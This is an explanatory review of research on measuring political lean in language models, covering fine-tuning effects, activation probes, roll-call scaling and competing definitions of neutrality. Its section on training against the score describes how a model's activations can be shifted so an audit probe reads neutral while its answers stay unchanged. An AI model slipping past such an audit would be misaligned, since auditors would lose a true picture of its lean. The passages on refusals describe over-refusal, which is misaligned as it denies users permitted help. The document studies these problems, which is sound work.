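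Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much milder training data. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and academic, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and measured its lean on ten subjects outside the training data, such as the environment and criminal justice. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 1. A positive change in this study is a move to the left, unlike on the usual scales.

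| Training data | Examples | Average change on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Workplace advice focused on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

The two economics versions ended up 0.354 apart, more than a third of the scale, on subjects their training never mentioned. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. The balanced version also moved to the right of the original GPT-4.1, so comparing the left and right versions with each other is safer than comparing either with the original.

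Judges from three other developers' models or versions gave nearly the same pattern of scores, but the effect was smaller elsewhere. On an established set of opinion questions that needs no judge, the original model scored 0.05, compared with 0.07 after left-leaning training and 0.01 after right-leaning training. In Gemma 3 12B, the two economics versions differed by only about 0.13. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the effect of the left-leaning training data and removed most of the effect of the right-leaning data.

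The results show that answers on different subjects are linked, but not that they share one direction in the model's activations. Graham and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that the model infers what kind of person would write the training answers and then answers other questions as that person. Such a person may lean left on some subjects and right on others. For example, a version trained to prefer classical music moved right on several social questions but left on the environment, a mix of views typical of a certain kind of professor.

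Evidence from inside models also points to a mixture of general and topic-specific components. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained left and right versions of four models on each of six topics and looked for neurons, the individual units in a layer's MLP, that differed between the two versions. About 4.35% of neurons differed on every topic, and another 0.65% differed on some topics but not all. Copying the first group's activations from a right-trained model into the original shifted its answers to the right across topics. Copying the second group's activations mainly shifted its answers on the topic the right-trained model had been trained on.

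Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so the link between topics can't depend on those neurons alone.

### What a single score can hide

Suppose two models each answer many questions on healthcare and policing. Their positions run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and the probability of a conservative answer at position $\theta$ is $\text{logit}^{-1}(4\theta)$.

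| | Healthcare position | Policing position | Average | Conservative answers on healthcare | Conservative answers on policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 3% | 97% |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Both models have an average score of 0, but Model A almost always gives liberal answers about healthcare. Aldahoul and colleagues argue that moderate averages can hide extreme positions that cancel out. The average predicts Model A's answers no better than a coin flip, while separate scores for the two subjects predict 97% of them correctly. For Model B, separate scores predict no better than the average.

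The usual test, which measures how much a second dimension improves overall classification, could easily miss this. If Model A joined a scaling of 440 legislators whose positions on healthcare and policing always matched, a second dimension would correct 47% of the model's answers but improve overall classification by only about 0.1 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the total would keep one dimension and report that the model is moderate. Auditors therefore have to calculate the gain for each model separately. Political scientists already have a method for actors like Model A. Carroll lists a 2021 statistical model by Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland that lets a legislator's ideal point differ between policy areas.

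Separate scores still depend on the prompt. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) placed seven commercial models on four axes, both under 12 political personas and with no persona. The persona accounted for 88% of the variation on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while differences between models accounted for less than 3% on either. These figures are high partly because the researchers chose personas that covered a wide range. But an auditor who gave two models different prompts and compared their economic scores would mostly be measuring the effect of the prompts.

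## Could roll-call scaling be run on the activations themselves?

The probes described so far take their political scale from existing sources. Kim and colleagues use DW-NOMINATE scores, and Tam uses party labels. Roll-call scaling starts without a scale and estimates positions from the choices themselves.

No published study appears to have run a roll-call model on activations. The mathematics allows it, because the method needs only a table whose columns tend to separate the rows in similar ways. The hard part is deciding what the rows and columns should be.

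### Why not scale the raw numbers?

An auditor could build a table with a row for each politician and a column for each of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream, then use principal components analysis to find the line along which the politicians differ most. Political scientists have done something similar with a much simpler network. Rheault and Cochrane (2019), in *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora*, trained a small network to predict each word of a speech from up to 20 words on either side. They added an input for the speaker's party in that Congress, and the network learned 200 numbers for each party in each Congress, which they call a party embedding.

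The first principal component of these embeddings correlated at about 0.92 with the parties' average DW-NOMINATE scores from 1921 to 2016, although the network received no votes or ideology scores. The component also put 86% of pairs of House embeddings in the right order. With two parties and 48 Congresses, though, about half of the pairs compare Democrats with Republicans, so a measure that separated the parties perfectly but ordered each party's Congresses at random would get 75% right. If the component ordered every pair between the parties correctly, it ordered about 71% of the pairs within a party correctly.

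The second component separated South from North in the United States, government from opposition in Britain, and Quebec's separatists from the other parties in Canada. Rheault and Cochrane had added inputs for whether the speaker held a cabinet post in Britain and Canada, and for the speaker's province in Canada, to keep these from distorting the parties' positions. An auditor of a language model would need similar controls for style and topic.

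Burnham (2023), in *Semantic Scaling*, objects that methods like this one leave it unclear which features of language determine the positions. The question "What do y'all think about Biden?" expresses no opinion, but a method that scales everything a person writes may count "y'all" as conservative because the word is more common in the American South, where Biden is less popular. The phrases nearest the right-hand end of Rheault and Cochrane's House scale include "free enterprise", but also "Missouri River" and "wheat", which are likely examples of this problem.

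The objection is stronger for a large language model, because its activations carry information about far more than politics. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) used principal components analysis on activations without any labels and recovered axes of writing style, which another model then named. Raw activations also have no equivalent of a vote on a particular bill, because a single number in the residual stream has no fixed meaning. Rotating the space doesn't change where principal components analysis places the politicians, but it would change the result of a scaling model that estimates a slope and an error for each column.

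Burnham instead works out what each text supports before scaling. Burnham collected 425,028 tweets and newsletter sentences from 433 members of Congress and had a language model classify whether each one supported or opposed a bill, a policy, a party or a politician. An item response model then estimated positions from the counts. These estimates correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.95, but they depended on the choice of items. Including statements about party leaders placed the Squad further right than their reputation would suggest, because they criticised Democratic leaders more often than their colleagues did.

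An auditor could follow the same order with activations, first reducing each one to a score for one statement, such as "Congress should abolish the estate tax", and then scaling the scores.

### Simulated speakers or separate models?

If the rows are politicians whom one model simulates, the result is a map of that model's picture of politics. Researchers have already made such maps from models' answers. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, ChatGPT chose the more conservative senator in each of 5,151 pairs, which covers every possible pairing of 102 senators. The Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into positions by assuming that

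$$\Pr(i \text{ chosen over } k) = \text{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i-\theta_k)$$

so a senator who wins nearly every comparison ends up far to the right. The positions correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans. Repeating all the comparisons gave almost identical positions.

In *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, O'Hagan and Schein (2024) asked a model to score each senator's ideology with a number. They had set out to show that this was a terrible idea, but the scores correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE. Pairwise comparison is less flexible but more reliable. It is also an easier task, since *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) reports that language models can rank party positions even when they cannot place them on a scale.

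Neither map shows where the model itself stands, because a far-left model and a far-right model could agree perfectly about which senator is more conservative. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) adds that scores like these are closer to measuring how people perceive politicians than how politicians behave.

Measuring lean requires the rows to be models, or checkpoints (saved versions) of one model from different stages of training. Each would process the same statements without a persona. But different models' activations don't share coordinates. Models differ in how many numbers they use for each token, and the 17th number in one doesn't correspond to the 17th in another.

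A score for each statement avoids this problem, as long as the scores have comparable units. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a separate truth probe for each model and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Suppose known falsehoods average −3 and known truths average 5 in one model, while in another they average 10 and 30. Raw scores from the two models can't be compared directly. After rescaling, a disputed statement that scored 1 in the first model is at 0.5, halfway between the averages for falsehoods and truths, and one that scored 25 in the second is at 0.75.

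Another approach is to build shared coordinates. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes one dictionary of sparse autoencoder features for several models. For one of its features, the passages ranked first, fifth and tenth in Qwen3 were also among the top ten in the other three models. A shared dictionary would let an auditor compare how strongly different models respond to the same political content, but a feature that activates on an argument for gun rights doesn't show whether the model accepts that argument.

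Checkpoints of one model are easier to compare. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on a base model worked almost as well on its later versions, and vice versa. But some kinds of training can shift the direction a probe finds. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth probes from before and after training. The cosine between them was about 0.97 when the model was trained to play a historical figure, but only about 0.58 when it was trained on harmful material that made it misbehave broadly. Training a probe on each checkpoint and testing it on the others would show whether a single direction, like the one Tam used for both the base and the instruct model, is enough.

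Scaling also needs many models, but only a few dozen widely used ones have published weights. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) shows one way to get more. It used prompts, examples and further training to make 73 to 89 variants of each of three models, then ran a factor analysis of 19 behavioural traits. The same three factors appeared in all three models. Researchers making a political version would have to choose the variants carefully. If half were trained to be liberal and half conservative, a left-right dimension would appear whatever the original model was like.

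### The missing vote

A roll-call vote records a choice, but an activation for "Congress should abolish the estate tax" may show only that the model can identify the proposal as conservative. The dataset that Fulay and colleagues built for their study of truth and politics contains 13,855 pairs of matching left- and right-wing statements. In a check of 300 pairs, an OpenAI model gave only the expected label to 295 of the left-wing statements and 292 of the right-wing ones, which demonstrates political knowledge rather than support for the statements.

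Using recognition as the vote would also make the scaling fail. If every model places the estate tax statement equally far to the right, the statement's column contains the same number in every row and can't separate the models. An internal vote has to measure the model's response to the statement.

| Possible vote | What the auditor records | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | How much likelier "agree" is than "disagree" | A forced answer reveals the default stance |
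| Truth probe | Where the statement falls between known falsehoods and truths | Political proposals can be true or false |
| Endorsement probe | Whether the activation resembles those for positions the model chose before | The earlier choices were stable, and the pattern carries over to new subjects |
| Main axis of judgement | The position on the line along which activations vary most while the model judges statements | Agreement causes the largest differences |
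| Contrast pair | The difference in score between two opposed statements | The statements differ only in their position |

Answer probabilities are the easiest to obtain. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6 and "disagree" 0.2, its score is $\ln(0.6/0.2)=1.10$. If the probabilities are 0.41 and 0.39, the score is 0.05, although the most likely answer is still "agree". Debevc and colleagues scored the Political Compass from probabilities to remove the noise from sampling individual replies. But this score comes from the end of the network, so it measures the output more precisely but can't be used to detect a lean that the output hides. It also has the weaknesses of forced choice, including the sensitivity to who is asking that Törnberg and Schimmel found.

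A truth probe doesn't require the model to answer, but it is poorly suited to political proposals. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe with only two categories must classify a contested claim as true or false even when neither fits. "Congress should abolish the estate tax" is a recommendation, and a probe trained on facts about cities and chemistry may classify it arbitrarily.

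Evidence is mixed on whether truth scores change when a model adopts a persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical figures such as Darwin, the models asserted those figures' outdated beliefs, but the truth probe mostly still scored these beliefs as false. Kozlowski and colleagues, by contrast, saw truth scores for disputed political claims change drastically when the model took on a partisan persona. The kind of claim may explain the difference. Physicists have settled whether light travels through an ether, so a model has a firm answer to that question, but its answer to a political dispute may depend more on who is speaking.

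The best evidence for an endorsement probe comes from Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?* They asked six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, and made each model choose a side six times per question. In a new conversation, a user leaned toward one side and asked for help. The researchers trained probes on the three models with published weights to detect whether the user's side matched the model's earlier choice.

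Ministral 14B's policy advice followed the user's lean almost perfectly, so it revealed little about the model's own choice. The probe still identified that choice with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Steering along the probe's direction reversed the advice in two of the three models, so the information can affect what a model writes.

This is close to what an internal scaling needs, but the probe was trained on the model's own forced choices, so it can't correct them. The fifty policy questions, each with two possible leans, also give only about 100 distinct prompts. A probe trained on one subject worked on others, but the directions differed between subjects, so an auditor should test each subject separately before combining scores for subjects such as taxes and abortion.

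Some models may have little lean to detect. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both declined to reach a verdict in about 88% of their replies on policy. When Pradhan and colleagues forced them to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on only 4%. A useful internal vote would separate these two models, which look alike to a user. But the vote could also mislead, since Muse never expressed a view as its own in its 282 scored replies on policy.

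Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, came closest to finding a model's "vote", its support for or opposition to a statement, without using labels from another source. They recorded activations while Qwen2.5-14B judged 175 value statements, such as whether abortion should be a legal option, and ran a principal components analysis. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.892 with how strongly the model supported each statement. No other component's correlation exceeded 0.3. They found a similar axis in seven other models, so an auditor could use each model's own axis without needing the models to share coordinates.

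The rows of this analysis were statements, and its main axis ran from "oppose" to "support". The axis could therefore serve as a vote, but it is not a left-right scale, because a model could support a left-wing statement and a right-wing statement equally. Lu and colleagues also chose the statements so that the model would support about half of them, which makes support more likely to account for the largest differences between statements.

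Lu and colleagues' axis doesn't distinguish agreement from truth, either. Its correlation with an axis for judging whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet was 0.995. Sturgeon and colleagues, however, found almost no overlap (a cosine of −0.003) between truth and a direction for what a historical figure would have believed. These results needn't conflict, because Lu and colleagues measured the model's own judgement, while Sturgeon and colleagues' direction separated beliefs that the model may only have associated with someone else.

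Contrast pairs can improve any of these votes by removing the model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given. Suppose a model scores 1.2 on "Congress should raise the minimum wage" and 0.9 on "Congress should not raise the minimum wage". Half the sum, 1.05, is its tendency to agree with either statement, and half the difference, 0.15, is its preference for raising the wage. An auditor who used only the first statement would report strong support.

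A single reading of an internal vote may be unreliable. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) tracked a direction for agreement through conversations and found that, on average, the reading switched sides on more than half of the turns. Averaging many readings would help if the switches are noise, but some could be real changes in response to the conversation.

### Three models and four statements

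With a score $s_{mj}$ for each model $m$ and statement $j$, the scaling model is

$$s_{mj} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's position, $\alpha_j$ is how much a model at position zero agrees with the statement, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the statement separates left from right. The error $\varepsilon_{mj}$ covers everything else. This is the item response model for votes, except that the score is continuous instead of Yea or Nay and $\alpha_j$ has a plus sign.

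The scores in this table are invented. A positive score means agreement.

| Statement | Model A | Model B | Model C | $\alpha_j$ | $\beta_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the estate tax | −1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ban assault-style rifles | 1.45 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| Allow more offshore drilling | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Public libraries are useful | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0 |

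Each $\alpha_j$ is the statement's average score, because the auditor has set the models' average position to 0. The rest of the estimation alternates between statements and models, as in roll-call scaling. If the current guess puts the models at −1, 0 and 1, each slope is half the gap between Models C and A, so the slope for the estate tax is $(0.50+1.50)/2=1.0$. With the slopes in hand, each model's position is

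$$\theta_m=\frac{\sum_j \beta_j\,(s_{mj}-\alpha_j)}{\sum_j\beta_j^2}$$

For Model A, this gives $(-1.00-0.76-0.24)/2.00=-1$. Models B and C come out at 0 and 1. The guess was already right, so the procedure stops, though a worse guess would have needed more rounds.

The method doesn't use the political side of any statement. It finds that the models more willing to abolish the estate tax are also more willing to allow drilling and less willing to ban the rifles. The auditor then labels their end of the scale "right". The statement about libraries gets a slope of zero because all three models agree with it equally. As with legislators, Model B's score of zero doesn't mean it is neutral.

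Twelve scores are far too few for a real audit, because the scaling model has nine free numbers to fit them: four averages, four slopes and three positions, minus two for fixing the centre and unit of the scale. With 40 language models and 200 statements, there would be 8,000 scores and 438 free numbers. The auditor could then leave some scores out of the fit and test whether the positions predict them. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which fits a factor model with language models as rows, keeps only the factors that explain more variation than almost all of the factors in 500 sets of random data. It also reports each model's position relative to the other models in the sample.

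### Adding legislators

Bridging items can connect the scale to a legislature. Suppose Congress has voted on the estate tax, the rifle ban and drilling, and scaling its votes gives the following log-odds of a Yea for a member at position $x$. These figures are also invented.

| Bill | Log-odds of Yea |
|---|---|
| Abolish the estate tax | $4x$ |
| Ban assault-style rifles | $1-4x$ |
| Allow more offshore drilling | $2x$ |

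The auditor can hold these values fixed and find the position that best fits each model's scores, using the same formula as before. For Model A,

$$x_A=\frac{4(-1.50)-4(1.45-1)+2(-0.40)}{4^2+4^2+2^2}=\frac{-8.6}{36}=-0.24$$

Models B and C score 0.01 and 0.23. If the average Democrat is at −0.4 and the average Republican at 0.5, all three models fall between the two averages.

This calculation makes the strong assumption that a model's log-odds of "agree" are equivalent to a legislator's log-odds of voting Yea. If training made Model A more confident and doubled all its scores, its position would move from −0.24 to −0.59, further left than the average Democrat, even though its most likely answer to every question stayed the same. Rescaling with uncontroversial statements, as Sturgeon and colleagues did for truth, would make the models comparable with each other, but not with legislators.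 To compare them with legislators, the auditor would need to estimate how confident each model is in general, which takes many more than three bridging items.

Letting only the legislators define the space also prevents a large group of models from distorting it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) built a political space from the answers of 184 Swiss parliamentarians to 67 questions, then used language models' answers to place them in it. An internal scaling could keep this design, or the similar one of Chen and colleagues, and replace the models' answers with internal scores. Each model's position based on internal scores could then be compared directly with its position based on answers to see where they diverge.

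### How much would the wording matter?

Research on non-political probes suggests caution about using models as rows. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote 36 combinations of prompts containing the same tasks and built a direction from each. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The correlation between a model's size and its score could be 0.94 or −0.82, depending on the prompt wording.

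The four models came from one family and may really have differed little, which would make their share of the variance small under any method. The more useful finding is that different wordings put the models in different orders. One can include this in the scaling model with a term for each combination of model and wording $w$:

$$s_{mjw}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\theta_m+\gamma_{mw}+\varepsilon_{mjw}$$

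Suppose every slope is 1, the models' true positions have a standard deviation of 0.5, and $\gamma_{mw}$ has a standard deviation of 1. With a single wording, only $0.25/(0.25+1)=20\%$ of the variance between models' scores would reflect their positions, even with unlimited statements, because $\gamma_{mw}$ shifts a model's score on all of them at once. With 16 wordings, the share would be $0.25/(0.25+1/16)=80\%$. In Noël's estimates, reliability similarly rose from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited test items, but to 0.541 with unlimited wordings.

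*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that auditors decide in advance how small a bias they want to detect, then calculate how many texts they need. If they use fewer texts and find no bias, they should report that the audit was too small to tell. The paper also advises against reading the last layer and warns that a more flexible probe rarely makes up for too little data.

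### Cost, access and training against the score

Storage needn't be a serious obstacle. Tam reduced 6.6 terabytes of activations to 50 gigabytes by keeping only those for the last token of each tweet. An audit with 1,000 statements in 16 wordings would produce 16,000 activations per layer. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, these would take up about 131 megabytes for one layer and 4.2 gigabytes for all 32. Larger models need more expensive hardware to run, but the auditor can still discard each activation after calculating its score.

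Access is a harder problem. Outsiders studying a closed model can use only its text, plus its answer probabilities if the developer's interface reveals them. The developer could run the probes itself and publish one score per statement without releasing any weights, but outsiders would have to trust that it had run them correctly.

Outside assessors working inside the companies could check this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from the nonprofit METR now had access much like its employees'. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors who would work inside the company. Both companies can redact some of what the assessors publish. To audit a model's politics through its activations, assessors would also need permission to record them, which for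 OpenAI's assessors depends on the scope they have agreed with the company.

The score may stop measuring lean if developers use it as a training target. In the earlier two-number example, a probe with weights 0.4 and 0.2 scored the activation (−2, 1) at −0.6, while the next layer used only the first number minus twice the second, or −4. Training that penalised the probe's score could move the activation to (−0.8, 1.6). The probe would then give a central score of 0, but the next layer would still use −0.8 − 3.2 = −4, so the model would write the same answers as before.

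A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the audit's statements, wordings and probes out of training. Assessors could also train a new probe after each round of model training and check whether its scores still predict the model's answers to statements that neither they nor the developer have used.

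## What should neutrality mean, and where would its zero lie?

Scaling can show that one model is to the left of another, or of the average senator, but the zero on any such scale is arbitrary. To call a model neutral, an auditor has to choose a reference point and defend the choice. Developers, governments and researchers have chosen different reference points, and the same model can look neutral by one definition and partisan by another.

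### The median voter and the midpoint between parties

The median voter has as many voters to the left as to the right. If opinions fall on a single line and people vote for whichever option is closer to their own, the median voter's position beats any other in a two-way vote. It also has the smallest total distance to everyone else's position, which makes it a natural choice of zero for a tool that the whole electorate uses.

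A model placed at the median opinion can reproduce the majority's mistakes. In the 1950s most Americans disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and such a model would have expressed the same view. A median is also defined on only one scale at a time. The median voter on taxes may be well to the right of the median on abortion, so an auditor would need a separate zero for each subject.

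Setting zero at the midpoint between the two main parties treats both sides equally and doesn't depend on opinion polls. But a party can pull the midpoint toward itself by becoming more extreme. If the parties average −0.4 and 0.5, the midpoint is 0.05. If the right-wing party then moves to 0.9, the midpoint moves to 0.25, and a model whose answers haven't changed is now 0.2 further to the left of "neutral". In countries with many parties, it also isn't clear which two should count.

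A model can be right of one of these zeros and left of the other. In the American voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, the median voter stood at about 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the average strong Democrat to 1 for the average strong Republican. The midpoint between those two groups is 0.5, so a model at 0.4 is right of the median voter and left of the midpoint. The table adds two invented countries, one further left and one further right.

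| Country | Supporters of the two main parties | Median voter | Midpoint | Model at 0.4, from the median voter | Model at 0.4, from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 to the right | 0.1 to the left |
| Country A | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 to the right | 0.4 to the right |
| Country B | 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 to the left | 0.4 to the left |

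The model gives the same answers in every row. A developer that sells one model worldwide can't put it at the political centre of all three countries unless its answers change with the user's location.

Both definitions require a score of zero inside the model, but an auditor can't use a probe's own zero, since Tam's instruct model scored 0.169 on phrases that it completed in a balanced way. An auditor could place the model and a sample of voters on a joint scale and subtract the median voter's position from the model's. For the party midpoint, the auditor would subtract the average of the two parties' scores. That average is −0.003 on the tweet probe's scale, but it applies only to tweets.

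### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

An auditor can also test for neutrality without locating a centre, by sending the model two requests that differ only in their political side and checking whether it helps equally with both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In a given pair, one prompt might ask for a persuasive essay on the Democrats' healthcare policy and the other for an essay on the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

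Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison slightly favours Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt written to make them even-handed but ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt.

The judge is another source of doubt. When GPT-5 graded the same replies, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. But if both judges pass about 90% of pairs, they would agree on about 82% by chance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two judges differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

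A model can't always argue opposing sides equally well and stay accurate. It can write equally good essays for and against the estate tax, but it would have to invent evidence to argue equally well that vaccines cause autism and that they don't. Anthropic accounts for this in its guidelines by asking Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus and to stay accurate on every topic, though someone still has to decide where consensus exists.

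OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also varies the political slant of the prompt, but it checks answers for specific faults instead of comparing pairs. It lists five: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. The test has about 500 prompts, with five versions of a question for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

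The worst averages were 0.138 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. The scale also doesn't distinguish left from right, so a model that always favoured Democrats and one that always favoured Republicans could both score 0.1. OpenAI's zero therefore means an absence of faults, not a position at the political centre.

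Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect on the models' objectivity. The cause could be the models or the prompts, which aren't exactly matched. On immigration, the liberal version mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country doesn't use its military.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. By contrast, Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site, describes a Washington Post test in which 80% of ChatGPT's answers presented positions associated with the left. The two figures rest on different models, questions, definitions of bias and denominators. OpenAI's denominator includes all responses, and most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all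 responses would be 1% of the political ones. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of bias.

The internal counterpart of equal treatment is a mirrored response to mirrored prompts. If $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the projection scores for the left and right versions of a request, and $c$ is the chosen centre, the condition is

$$\frac{s_L+s_R}{2}=c$$

With $c=0.1$, scores of −0.6 and 0.8 meet the condition, while scores of −0.6 and 0.4 miss it by 0.2 to the left. The word associations that Kozlowski and colleagues measured under liberal and conservative personas nearly mirrored each other. However, the condition still contains $c$, so an auditor who moves from comparing texts to comparing scores must again choose a zero.

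### Should every user get the same answer?

Equal treatment can also apply to users. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this uniform neutrality. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a liberal state and a conservative one. They also describe the opposite, reflective neutrality, in which the model adopts each user's slant, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thought without judging it. This gives users more control but may reinforce what they already believe. A model can't satisfy both definitions. Existing audits have found answers that change with the asker, which is a failure under uniform neutrality but a success under reflective neutrality.

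If a user mentions being a Republican, the model's activations have to change because the prompt now contains that word, but under uniform neutrality its support for a proposal shouldn't. To test this internally, an auditor would compare a measure of the model's support for the same statement, such as an agreement score computed from its activations, after introductions from users of different parties.

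### Declining to take sides

Abstention is the simplest definition of neutrality to explain. A company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people has unusual influence, and by keeping the chatbot out of political disputes, it leaves voters to settle them.

A refusal can do harm if it keeps members of a minority from learning their rights, as Fisher and colleagues point out. Refusals are also partisan if a model refuses requests from only one side. A partial answer may be taken as an endorsement, for example when a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the current share is 30%. OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model. OpenAI lists them as one of five faults, and Anthropic reports them separately, at 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% for Llama 4.

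Abstention corresponds to a political direction that has no effect on the output. The auditor removes the direction, regenerates the answers and checks whether anything political has changed. No finite test can prove there is no effect. If the answers to 300 randomly chosen political prompts don't change, up to 1% of such prompts could still be affected, at the 95% confidence level.

Models that abstain equally often can also differ greatly when forced to choose, as Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B did.

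### A fair range of views

A model can also answer by setting out every reasonable view, which gives users the material to make up their own minds. Fisher and colleagues base this definition of neutrality on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people in a free society will always hold conflicting but reasonable views.

Rawls left "reasonable" vague, and deciding what it covers is political. Fisher and colleagues tested models on 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and decided in advance that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Presenting two sides would be absurd for the Declaration's ban on slavery, but the Declaration also includes a right to medical care, and American parties disagree about how far the government should guarantee it.

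An answer that covers both sides can still favour one. For example, a 200-word answer about the estate tax might give three arguments on each side, but devote 120 words to those for keeping the tax and 40 to those for abolishing it. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) measured this kind of emphasis in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*. They asked eight models neutral questions on 28 topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, and requested answers of several lengths. They then compared the answers with a list of 243 main arguments written by a professional debater.

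Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on the list. As the limit fell to 50 words, the arguments that remained were more often socially libertarian and economically left-wing. On topics with a social dimension, 62.5% of answers opened with a libertarian argument. Models dismissed 9.6% of the authoritarian arguments they opened with, compared with 2.0% of the libertarian ones. The economic results pointed left but rest on only nine topics.

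Both this study and Anthropic's tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, which scored 94% and 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's. The results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for two users who request opposing arguments and still emphasise one side when a third user asks an open question. The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of ChatGPT also found that personalised answers differed mainly in emphasis, with no substantial differences in sources or tone.

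Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results also show how a reported lean depends on where zero is set. Their list contains slightly more left-wing than right-wing arguments, so a model that treated every argument alike would score +0.063 on the economic scale, where positive means left. Grok 4 scored about +0.015 on the measure of which arguments a model includes. That is left of zero, as they report for every model, but about 0.048 to the right of a model that treated every argument alike.

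Equal emphasis is also the right standard only if the arguments on each side are equally good. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan state that they didn't measure whether the arguments were sound. If the evidence that the death penalty deters murder is weak, a good answer should give the deterrence argument less space.

### Positions that models will not voice

Fair range can also mean the range of views a model can argue when asked. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) borrows the idea of the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable at a given time. The researchers told 27 models to write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as characters with extreme views, such as a right-wing authoritarian, and then measured how much of the compass the essays covered.

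| Model | Default economic position | Default social position | Share of the compass covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |

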